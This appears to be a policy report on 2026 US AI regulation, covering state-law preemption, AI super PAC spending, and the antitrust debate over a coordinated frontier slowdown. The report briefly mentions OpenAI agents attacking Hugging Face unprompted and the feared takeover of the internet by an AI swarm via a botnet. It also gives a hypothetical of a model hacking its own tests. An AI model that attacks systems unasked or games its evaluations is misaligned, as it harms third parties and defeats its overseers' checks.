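| FTC policy statement, July 2026 | Treat laws like Colorado's 2024 AI Act as preempted where they conflict with federal rules | None | Proposed |
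| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Freeze laws on AI development for three years | Audits of the leading developers twice a year | Draft, followed by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Bar new state duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports | Outside evaluation for catastrophic risk | Pending, with a rewrite under way |

The FTC's proposal depends on the federal ban on deceptive business practices. Trump's order had claimed that Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to give false answers to avoid unequal results for different groups. If so, a company that obeyed the Colorado law would be deceiving its customers and breaking federal law. The claim about false answers is doubtful, because Colorado had required companies to take reasonable care against discrimination, and a company could do that by fixing or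 withdrawing a biased tool. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, told the FTC that it had no authority to preempt state law in any case.

When the FTC acted, Colorado had already repealed the law at the centre of the federal campaign, as Sequeira (2026) describes in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the law, and on 14 May, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notice to consumers. Broadband Breakfast reports EPIC's complaint that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The suits may have achieved their purpose even without a ruling, since a legislature that expects years of litigation has a reason to weaken its law.

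Minnesota kept its ban, with a penalty of $500,000 per violation, on tools that create realistic nude images from pictures of clothed people. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that it violated freedom of speech. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Justice Department took xAI's side. On 4 September a federal judge refused to suspend the law, and xAI appealed. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* explains that the judge relied mainly on xAI's delay of nearly three months and its failure to show irreparable harm. The ruling therefore settles little about free speech and nothing about preemption. xAI, which asked courts to strike down state AI laws in both Colorado and Minnesota, was one of the country's largest developers, not a startup.

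Like the bank regulators' rulings on state mortgage laws, the executive actions bypassed Congress. They are therefore more plausible examples of corrosive capture than the moratorium, which elected legislators debated and rejected. Proving capture would still require evidence that companies sought these particular actions and helped bring them about.

### Ceilings and floors

Congress had passed no preemption law by December 2026, and Democrats take control of the House in January. The June draft from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had failed to win over Trahan's fellow Democrats. Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed it within two days, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group also thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

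Their next attempt, the FRONTIER Act, was narrower. It lets states keep their general laws, protections for minors, rules for government purchasing, and rules for the businesses and people who use AI. On 19 November Trahan went further and proposed "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force.

Whether a federal law sets a floor or a ceiling for state rules decides which camp gets what it wants. If the federal law gave developers 72 hours to report a dangerous incident and a state gave them 24, a ceiling would cancel the state's deadline and a floor would keep it. Progressives could accept a floor because no state would lose a stronger rule. Investors would gain much less from it because states could still add different duties above the federal minimum. Courts would also have to decide what "more protective" means if, for example, a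 state required an audit every year but kept the results secret, while the federal law required one every two years and published them.

### Testing the patchwork premise

Under the patchwork argument, a company pays the fixed cost of complying with a rule once for each state that has one. If a hiring-software startup with revenue of $3 million spent $15,000 a year checking its product against each state's AI law, ten different laws would cost it 5 percent of its revenue, and fifty would cost it 25 percent. A company with revenue of $10 billion would spend less than 0.01 percent of its revenue on all fifty. But costs multiply this way only if many states have passed such laws, the laws cover startups, and they differ so much that work done for one state is useless in the next.

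Most of the roughly 1,000 state AI measures that supporters of preemption often cite are bills, not enacted laws. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that 38 states adopted or enacted in 2025. That total includes resolutions and laws that impose no requirements on software companies. For example, North Dakota banned the use of AI-powered robots to stalk people, and New York required state agencies to publish information about their automated decision tools.

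Even fewer laws bind model developers. The main ones on catastrophic risk are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. SB 53 and RAISE have revenue thresholds, so they impose no direct costs on startups. Some other laws do apply to small developers. California requires developers of any size to describe the training data of generative AI systems they offer to the public, and a startup that fine-tunes another company's model can count as a developer.

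The duties in the frontier laws differ but mostly don't conflict. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, while New York gives 72 hours. A developer that always meets the earlier deadline complies with both. It has to send two reports, but that is a small burden for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. New York's legislature amended RAISE in early 2026 to match most of SB 53, which brought the two states' laws closer together.

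The investors' premise is more convincing for laws on how people use AI. New York City requires employers to have hiring software audited for bias every year, and Illinois requires them to tell applicants when they use AI. Employers pass this work on to their software vendors, which are often small companies. A vendor can satisfy both rules at once, but complying with each new rule costs money, and these laws rarely exempt small vendors.

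This is a problem for anyone who supports the FRONTIER Act as a way to help startups. The bill would displace state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, which now bind mostly the largest developers. It would keep state rules for businesses that use AI, which are the ones a small vendor has to meet. The bill could still protect startups from a future state law with no revenue threshold. The 2025 moratorium would have removed both kinds of law, which would have saved the hiring startup money but cost job applicants the protection.

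Google and Meta's support for the moratorium is further evidence. If fifty sets of rules protected them from competition, they would have a reason to leave the rules alone. They may have judged that their own savings were worth more than any harm to their rivals, but they probably were not relying on the rules to keep competitors out.

### What the AI industry spent on the midterms

After Congress twice refused to limit state AI laws, the industry tried to change who gets elected to Congress. Most of the spending came from two networks of super PACs, which are committees that may raise unlimited money but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national standard that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards.

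Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, according to filings cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). On the other side, Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit tied to Public First, on the condition that the money not go to elections. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave $1 million of his own to the network. The condition is weaker than it seems, because a nonprofit can pay its staff with Anthropic's money and spend other donors' money on campaigns.

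AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Larger published figures count money raised, including by nonprofits. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million. Those affiliates include a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. The tracking site Citation Needed found that the network's three super PACs had raised only $75.8 million by July. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) put total gifts from AI companies and their leaders to super PACs and nonprofits at over $180 million.

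By late June, safety groups that support regulation, such as Public First, had spent nearly $28 million on the primaries, while opposing groups such as Leading the Future had spent $22 million, Fortune (2026) reported. The table shows some of the races that followed or drew the most comment, with figures from Sataua and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. A dash means neither source gives a figure.

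| Race | Leading the Future's network | Public First's network | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Micah Lasher |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham, together with a group that promotes data centres | – | Annie Andrews |
| Florida's 25th District | $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz | $857,426 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz |
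| Colorado's 8th District | – | About $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Manny Rutinel |
| Montana's 1st District | $590,428 for Aaron Flint | – | Sam Forstag |

Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act. His defeat was Leading the Future's most expensive success, but it is weak evidence that voters dislike AI regulation, because Lasher also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, the money seems to have been a liability. Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points.

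Leading the Future spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman had told OpenAI's staff he had no plans to give a second $25 million and had called the matter a distraction.

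### Who opposed the incumbents

Andreessen originally complained about large AI companies that use government to keep startups out. He nevertheless put money into the same fund, Leading the Future, as the president of OpenAI, the company whose call for licences had started the argument. The fund's biggest attack was on the co-author of a law that exempts startups and binds OpenAI. Bleeding the Future, a campaign against the fund, lists Joe Lonsdale on its website as another backer. Lonsdale warned in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were seeking an oligopoly. A supporter could answer that a national standard would help startups and giants alike, and that allies need not agree on everything. That answer reasonably supports preemption, but it does not support the complaint against incumbents.

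Public First cannot claim to oppose incumbents either, since its best-known funder, Anthropic, is one of the two leading developers. Its support for Bores is better evidence of sincerity than a public statement would be, because Bores's RAISE Act imposes duties on Anthropic itself. But Anthropic already did much of what the law requires, and Citation Needed notes that critics suspect the policies Anthropic promotes would benefit its business.

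Progressive groups came closer to opposing the whole industry, but they focused on one part of it. Bleeding the Future says it has brought together more than 50 organisations, including Sunrise and Indivisible, to ask politicians to reject Leading the Future, which it accuses of rigging the law for "Big Tech". A candidate could take that pledge and still welcome advertisements from a network that Anthropic helps to fund.

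The older technology giants spent mostly on state-level races. By August, more than $20 million in AI money had gone into those races, most of it from Meta and Google, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). With no federal law to override them, state legislators were still the most likely to regulate AI.

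## The 2026 dispute over an antitrust exemption for slowing AI

In September 2026, Dario Amodei raised the possibility that AI companies could jointly restrain themselves if the government gave them an antitrust exemption. Such an exemption lets competitors coordinate in ways competition law might otherwise forbid. Within a month, the Republican chairman of the FTC and two antimonopoly writers had attacked the idea.

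### What Amodei asked for

The request followed similar statements that summer. In June, the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, wrote that Anthropic would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. In July, employees of frontier companies issued *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) adopted the employees' phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and proposed a plan for putting it into practice.

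Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down now. AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, and in July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although nobody had asked them to. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He considers today's models worth studying and believes an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

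The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The waiver would cover the agreement among developers. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted a narrow waiver so that competitors could discuss safety without the talks creating a legal problem. Governments would have to permit the discussions but not take part in them.

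A company that slows down alone can expect to lose customers to its competitors. Amodei hoped that coordination would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI." His critics could quote that phrase against him, since a cartel also lets companies do less without losing customers to one another.

### Why a pact to slow down could be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Anyone who sues under it must show an agreement. If Anthropic decides alone to delay a model, there is no agreement, even if OpenAI later delays one for its own reasons.

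Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can respond that it also benefits competition enough to justify it, and the plaintiff can answer that they could have achieved the same benefit with less harm. Two developers who jointly built a tool for detecting cyberattacks would probably be judged this way. But courts condemn a few kinds of agreement "per se", without weighing their harms and benefits. These include price-fixing and agreements to limit output. Competitors who agree to produce less of something therefore cannot defend themselves by proving that it is bad for people.

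Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could treat a pact to slow AI as a limit on output. The pact would not limit how many customers each developer served, but the developers would be promising one another not to make or release better products. Felstead applies antitrust law to a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which evaluators test frontier models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the other developers stop work on similar models. Everyone resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how firmly the developers commit themselves.

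| Design | What the developers promise | Felstead's view of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pauses | Nothing, since each decides for itself under public pressure | Little |
| Shared auditor | Each signs its own contract with an auditor who runs the tests and triggers the pauses | Easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| Formal agreement | All promise one another to stop when a model fails | High, because a court might condemn it outright |

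The design for a pause with the least legal risk is also the weakest, because any developer can ignore it. Verification, a duty to notify rivals, and penalties for cheating would all make a pause more effective, but they would prove that the companies had made an agreement.

The developers might not win even if a court used the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition is good for people. Felstead thinks AI developers could try to distinguish their case, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from them, but he does not predict that this would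 work.

The possible damages are still large enough to worry a company's lawyers. Suppose 10 million people pay $20 a month for chatbots, and a jury finds that a pact reduced the value of the service to each of them by $2 a month for a year. The court would triple the $240 million loss to $720 million, and could make any one of the companies in the pact pay all of it.

### What developers may already share

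Much safety work does not involve slowing AI development. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) lists joint safety testing, sharing information and pooling resources, and argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter such work even when it is plainly beneficial. However, Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

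The kind of information matters most. If Anthropic tells Google that a certain training method taught a model to hack its own tests, both companies can build safer products and still compete. But if it tells Google that Anthropic's next model will not be ready before June, Google can relax until June. Safety talks could easily slide from one subject to the other, because the length of testing affects the release date.

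Several groups have asked the government to draw this line more clearly. In the legal publication Lawfare, Felstead suggested that Congress copy the antitrust exemption for sharing cybersecurity information. In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC opened a joint inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors. In its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, asked them to restore a 1996 safe harbour as a baseline and add wider protection for anonymous, combined or outdated data.

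The 1996 rule covered hospitals and doctors who shared figures on prices and costs. It required that a third party run the survey, that the data be more than three months old, and that every published figure include at least five participants. If the agencies applied the same conditions to frontier AI, a survey of the four companies that answered or discussed Amodei's plan would not qualify, because an average of so few companies could reveal individual companies' figures.

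The Mercatus Center told the same inquiry that collaboration in AI can be good for competition. It proposed asking whether a collaboration is likely to hurt consumers by restricting output, coordinating prices, excluding rivals or suppressing innovation. Joint safety research would usually pass that test, but a coordinated slowdown would be less likely to, since its purpose is to delay innovation.

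The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a group of antitrust experts in November. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought official guidance would be useful. The Chamber published their answers without names or a count, so they are only a rough guide to opinion in the field. Several recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. In 2020 the department used one to let six drug makers share information about factories for Covid-19 antibody treatments. The precedent is imperfect because the drug makers wanted to increase production, whereas AI companies would be agreeing to slow down.

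A business review letter also leaves consumers and state attorneys general free to sue. This is the best argument for an exemption passed by Congress, which could protect companies from antitrust suits by any plaintiff.

One of the Chamber's experts warned of a "long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. A case that reached the Supreme Court in 1988 shows how this can happen. Steel companies feared competition from plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires in buildings. They argued that plastic was a fire hazard and recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing it in the association's electrical code, which many governments adopt as law. The association voted to keep plastic out, and a plastic manufacturer sued and won. The steel companies' safety argument also served their commercial interest, as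 Amodei's may.

### OpenAI's reply and Buist v. Anthropic

Sam Altman endorsed the call to pace frontier AI development almost immediately and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk posted, "Dario is right." Two days after the essay, Altman added that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the next day that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

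Altman's remark does not settle whether the companies needed a waiver. They probably did not if they were only comparing test methods, but if they were discussing how fast to improve their models, they were taking the antitrust risk that Amodei had wanted the government to remove.

On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, accusing them of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial. They argue that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). No court had ruled on these claims when the Associated Press reported them on 21 September.

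The complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements, not leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as an acceptance. They also cite the waiver request as evidence, arguing that Amodei's statement that some talks would need a waiver shows the companies knew the risk, and that Altman's refusal to wait shows they went ahead anyway. If courts accepted this reasoning, it would discourage executives from asking the government for permission.

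Someone can agree with an essay without promising to do anything, and the case against SpaceXAI looks especially thin if it depends on a three-word post. Lehane's statement helps the plaintiffs more because it describes joint work, although companies can work together on safety without making a promise about speed. The plaintiffs would also have to show what they lost. They sued six days after the essay appeared, and a slowdown that began with it could hardly have affected anyone's subscription by then.

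The suit does not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs also do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. The plaintiffs would have little basis for objecting under American law, which generally lets competitors lobby the government together, even for a rule that would hurt their rivals. Antitrust law can therefore stop companies from agreeing privately to slow down, but it does little to stop them from seeking regulatory capture.

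### The exemption in the defence bill

Congress had considered an exemption before Amodei published his essay. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a "narrow" one for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year. On 18 September, the *Buist* plaintiffs pointed out that Congress had still not enacted an exemption. Gold found that the idea took on new significance because of the September campaign for a slowdown.

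In August, the legal scholars Schnabel and Crane (2026) also supported a narrower measure than an agreement to slow AI development. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* backed a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate joint work on AI security risks. A waiver limited to such work might let OpenAI warn Anthropic about a new kind of attack, but it wouldn't have to let the two agree to train their next models more slowly.

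Reports differ on how broad an exemption the companies wanted. Amodei publicly requested a narrow waiver, whereas Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies asking Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. If that account is accurate, the critics had good reason to doubt that the companies wanted only a narrow waiver.

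### The objections and the alternatives

Three days after the essay, Andrew Ferguson, by now the FTC's chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because he thought they wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, but the administration later dismissed the companies' bid as "moat-digging". David Sacks was likewise suspicious of any framework the laboratories designed for themselves.

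Republican senators Ted Cruz and Josh Hawley rejected an exemption the same day Ferguson did. In a Politico report reproduced by Mark (2026) in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’*, Cruz accused AI executives of trying to "lock in our monopoly status" and said that if they were about to destroy the world, they could simply stop. Hawley said he would never let three or four of the most powerful companies in history "collude together".

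Cruz's advice to stop was mocking but legally sound, because a company that slows down alone breaks no antitrust law. Mowshowitz, who fears extinction far more than Cruz does, makes the related point that a company can set a good example for the industry, as Anthropic aims to, from second place. But Anthropic wanted a joint pause because, if only the most careful company slowed down, a less careful one would take the lead.

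The progressive objections sound much like the Republican ones. Hanley and Rao of the Open Markets Institute, writing in the Washington Monthly, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, 2026). They nevertheless accept that safety talks may be needed, and they propose a structure for the talks until "real leadership" arrives in Washington. Under the law as Felstead describes it, such talks would be legally safest if they kept to hazards and test methods and excluded prices, customers and release dates.

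Karpf objects to the whole plan, starting with the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Karpf points out that those supervisors are backed by the threat of government fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If Anthropic's funders paid them well, he argues, they would not be independent, and if they earned a fifth of what the engineers beside them earned, they would soon apply for engineering jobs. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen and its client Enron. In a shorter piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public.

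The critics agree about the exemption but want different things in its place.

| Critic | Preferred alternative |
|---|---|
| Ferguson | Ordinary competition law, with AI policy left to the president |
| Sacks | Companies that take responsibility for safety without a framework of their own design |
| Cruz | Companies that fear a disaster stop by themselves |
| Hawley | Lawsuits by people whom AI has harmed, and compulsory federal evaluation of advanced models |
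| Hanley and Rao | Structured safety talks without an exemption |
| Karpf | Government enforcement, including the more aggressive FTC action that Lina Khan has called for |

Ferguson sees regulation and the exemption as parts of one plan to keep rivals out. Karpf objects to the companies regulating themselves, and would accept strict regulation if the government designed it. A law requiring developers to pause, enforced by public inspectors and heavy fines, would address most of Karpf's objections but strengthen Ferguson's.

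### Who would gain from a slowdown

One way to partly test the accusation that a slowdown would be a cartel is to ask who would profit, which depends on the details. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that nobody has defined pacing well enough to say, so opponents attack things its supporters do not want and supporters promise benefits it might not bring.

The leading developers could save money by slowing down together. Suppose four of them each spend $30 billion a year on research and training, mostly to keep up with one another. If they all halved that spending, each would save $15 billion a year and none would fall behind the others, though their customers would wait longer for better models. The savings alone would make this worth doing, so companies' support for a slowdown does not prove that they fear AI. However, they would also lose some revenue from better models,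 and those that have promised investors rapid growth might not achieve it.

Followers are a bigger problem for the cartel theory. A cartel fails if outsiders can supply what its members hold back. If the leading companies agreed to improve their models at half their former speed, the speed of a follower six months behind would depend on how much of its progress came from copying them.

| Follower's speed, compared with the leaders' old speed | Time to catch up |
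|---|---|
| Full speed, because it does its own research | 12 months |
| Three quarters, because it partly copies the leaders | 24 months |
| Half, because it only copies the leaders | Never |

An exemption alone would therefore be a poor way to protect a lead against a capable rival. It would work much better with a rule that slowed everybody, the combination Ferguson described. Amodei had said in August that he would prefer to hold back only the best models while others caught up. A law that did this would reduce the leaders' advantage and leave little for the cartel theory to explain, whereas one that set the same speed limit for every developer would keep the leaders ahead.

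A pact could also limit only what companies release. The leaders could then keep improving models internally, and followers would catch up with the products on sale without knowing how far behind they were. Amodei's embedded evaluators are supposed to prevent this by watching training as well as finished models. Foreign developers would be outside the pact unless their governments joined it, so Chinese companies might gain more than American startups.

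Ramzanali and Rajan warned that nobody could catch the company that is ahead when AI begins to improve itself. If they are right, doing nothing could also favour the leaders, and limiting AI's self-improvement would protect competition.

Anthropic has since taken two steps that require no agreement. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The 14-day wait is a fraction of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. This is weak evidence for the cartel theory because it covers one morning's trading in a single company, though a believer could take it as a sign that investors expect slower competition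 to raise profits. A similar rise in competitors' shares would be stronger evidence.

### Whether government supervision would change the answer

Supervision could make a large legal difference. Felstead calls an act of Congress the cleanest solution, because companies that stop work when a statute requires it are obeying the law, not conspiring. Such an act would make the exemption largely unnecessary. One of the Chamber's experts reached the same conclusion and recommended regulating AI in advance instead of trusting developers who had shown the wrong incentives. But Felstead thinks Congress is unlikely to act soon, which is the main practical argument for a waiver. He would attach conditions to prevent companies from using the waiver to hide ordinary collusion.

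The economic answer is less reassuring, because officials have supervised cartels before. In 1971 the Civil Aeronautics Board approved an agreement by American, TWA and United to cut flights on several transcontinental routes to fill more seats on the remaining flights. The board's approval protected the airlines from antitrust law. Public disclosure and official review did not stop the agreement from restricting output for the airlines' benefit.

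Supervision would therefore help only if the officials had their own evidence about the danger. If they relied on Anthropic and OpenAI to tell them when it was safe to speed up again, they would be approving whatever pace the companies preferred. A waiver would be easier to defend if it expired after a year, gave smaller developers a hearing, and let the government cancel it at any time. Amodei has suggested that governments need only permit the talks, which falls well short of these conditions.

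An American waiver would also leave companies that slowed AI development together open to an antitrust case in the European Union. Constantin points out that the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and that its only comparable safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

### The limits that Altman and Brockman proposed

On 30 November, the day Amodei published his legislative principles, OpenAI's leaders made a more specific proposal. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Altman and Greg Brockman want laboratories to agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

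They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December by publishing his company's figures and offering to work together. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also thought using it would push companies toward reinforcement learning, reward-based training that can make a model more capable without improving its score. A badly chosen measure could thus restrain only companies that use certain training methods, and each developer has a reason to prefer the measure that suits its own methods.

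Altman and Brockman's proposal is legally riskier than Amodei's original request. Amodei had asked for permission to discuss safety, whereas Altman and Brockman want competitors to agree on how good their products may become. Companies could follow these limits without fear of a suit if Congress wrote them into law. But if the companies adopted them by private agreement, the next plaintiffs would have a much stronger case than the four who sued in September, because the agreement would record what each company had promised not to build.

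## Cross-party alliances for and against AI safety regulation

Republican officials and antimonopoly writers opposed the antitrust waiver together without agreeing on an alternative. Political opponents can agree about AI in three ways. They can share a diagnosis, such as the belief that large companies use fear to shape the rules, oppose the same measure, or support the same remedy. Supporting the same remedy is much harder because allies who want to pass a law have to settle every clause. For a testing law, they have to decide who does the testing, whether it overrides state law, whether victims can sue and whether small developers are exempt. Even if each question had only two answers, there would be 16 possible laws, and allies who agreed on only three answers would still want different laws.

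Shared diagnosis is by far the most common form of cross-party alliance. In one week of September 2026, the conservative writer Ann Coulter argued that AI companies benefit from alarmism (Coulter 2026, *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!*), and the journalist Mollie Hemingway said the people behind the alarm wanted to censor opponents and keep out competitors after Trump leaves office (LaChance 2026, *Mollie Hemingway*). Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thought "capture" was too kind a word, because big business had created the rules and had no need to capture them. On the left, The New Republic had already mocked Dario Amodei in June for proposing how the government should regulate companies like his.

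Joint opposition to a measure is rarer but has had more effect. Progressives and the populist right helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99–1, but venture investors supported the moratorium. Only the waiver put progressives, investors and populists on the same side.

Progressives and the venture camp have come closest to agreeing on a remedy in the case of open weights, which Lina Khan and Y Combinator both favour. Support for mandatory testing also crosses party lines. Dean Ball, who worked in the Trump White House, and Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, jointly asked Congress to require audits by independent bodies under government oversight. The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* called their request regulatory capture disguised as bipartisan wisdom. By December 2026, no such alliance had produced a federal law on frontier AI safety.

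### Noah and Erickson in the same week

Two columns from that September show that writers can share a diagnosis without agreeing on what should follow from it. On 16 September, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for saying that AI needed no regulation, but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Erick Erickson's "Against AI Regulatory Capture", which The Alpena News also printed, came out two days later.

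Both columnists think the companies giving the warnings should not design the rules. Noah concludes that somebody else should, but Erickson doubts that anyone neutral is available. He expects a new agency to take its advice from nonprofits that Anthropic's investors fund, and to rely on METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and that David Sacks considers too close to Anthropic. A law written without the companies' help and enforced by government inspectors would meet Noah's condition, but Erickson would still ask who trained the inspectors and who advised them.

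Erickson's best argument is that Amodei's September essay asks for audits but does not mention lawsuits over harmful products. Unlike the fixed cost of an audit, liability grows with what a product does, so it would cost Anthropic more. He is right about the average cost, but a single large judgment that a giant would survive could bankrupt a startup. Other critics make the opposite complaint. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner lists Anthropic's support for new liability costs among the company's attempts to hold back newcomers. Amodei himself wrote in November that obeying a federal law should not shield a company from lawsuits.

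Some of Erickson's other evidence is weaker. He warns that Anthropic would clear a federal approval process "keyed to model size" and startups would not, but a size threshold normally exempts small developers. He also implies that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September led Senator Bernie Sanders to introduce a bill within days. Sanders had announced the bill on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September, after the column appeared. Erickson makes a stronger point when he says that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months at most, since this gives Coxon less authority on what executives say in private.

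In the last paragraph of the column's Patriot Post version, published on that conservative site, Erickson discloses that he had Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, write nearly all of it. A chatbot asked to connect a set of suspicious facts will usually connect them, so its conclusion adds no evidence beyond the facts themselves, but its authorship does not make the charge false either.

### Where each group stands

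The table gives each group's usual position on the main policies. "Split" marks a serious disagreement within the group, with an example of each side where there is a clear one.

| Policy | Progressives | Antimonopoly thinkers | Venture and libertarian critics | Populist right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing or approval before release | Split: Sanders wants federal approval, others prefer rules on harmful uses | Split: some would license users of cloud services and models, others distrust a regulator for AI alone | Against | Split: Hawley wants a compulsory test before release, Trump's allies do not |
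| Testing and audits | For, if companies do not control the testers | For, alongside limits on corporate power | Split: most oppose mandates, some accept disclosure rules | Split: Hawley wants mandates, Trump prefers voluntary audits |
| Liability for developers | For | For | Split: Andreessen would punish people who misuse AI, Erickson faults Amodei for leaving liability out | Hawley is for it, but there is no common position |
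| Federal preemption | Against, though some accept a federal floor | Mostly against | For | Split: Bannon and Hawley against, Trump for |
| Structural separation | Mostly for | For, but split over whether model companies may sell applications | Against | No common position, though Vance has praised Khan's work |
| Open weights | Split: some expect independence, others continued dependence | Split: some want public funding for open models, others see a tool of dominant companies | For | No common position |
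| Public computing | Mostly for, though many also oppose new data centres | For | Split: libertarians distrust public spending, investors want help for American AI | No common position |
| Ban on superintelligence | Split: Sanders for, many AI ethics critics think the danger imaginary | No common position | Against | Split: Bannon for, Trump against |

No policy has the support of all four groups. The populist right is divided on most policies that would bind developers directly, so its support depends on which faction has more influence. Progressives and antimonopoly thinkers agree most often, but they disagree about whether AI needs its own regulator.

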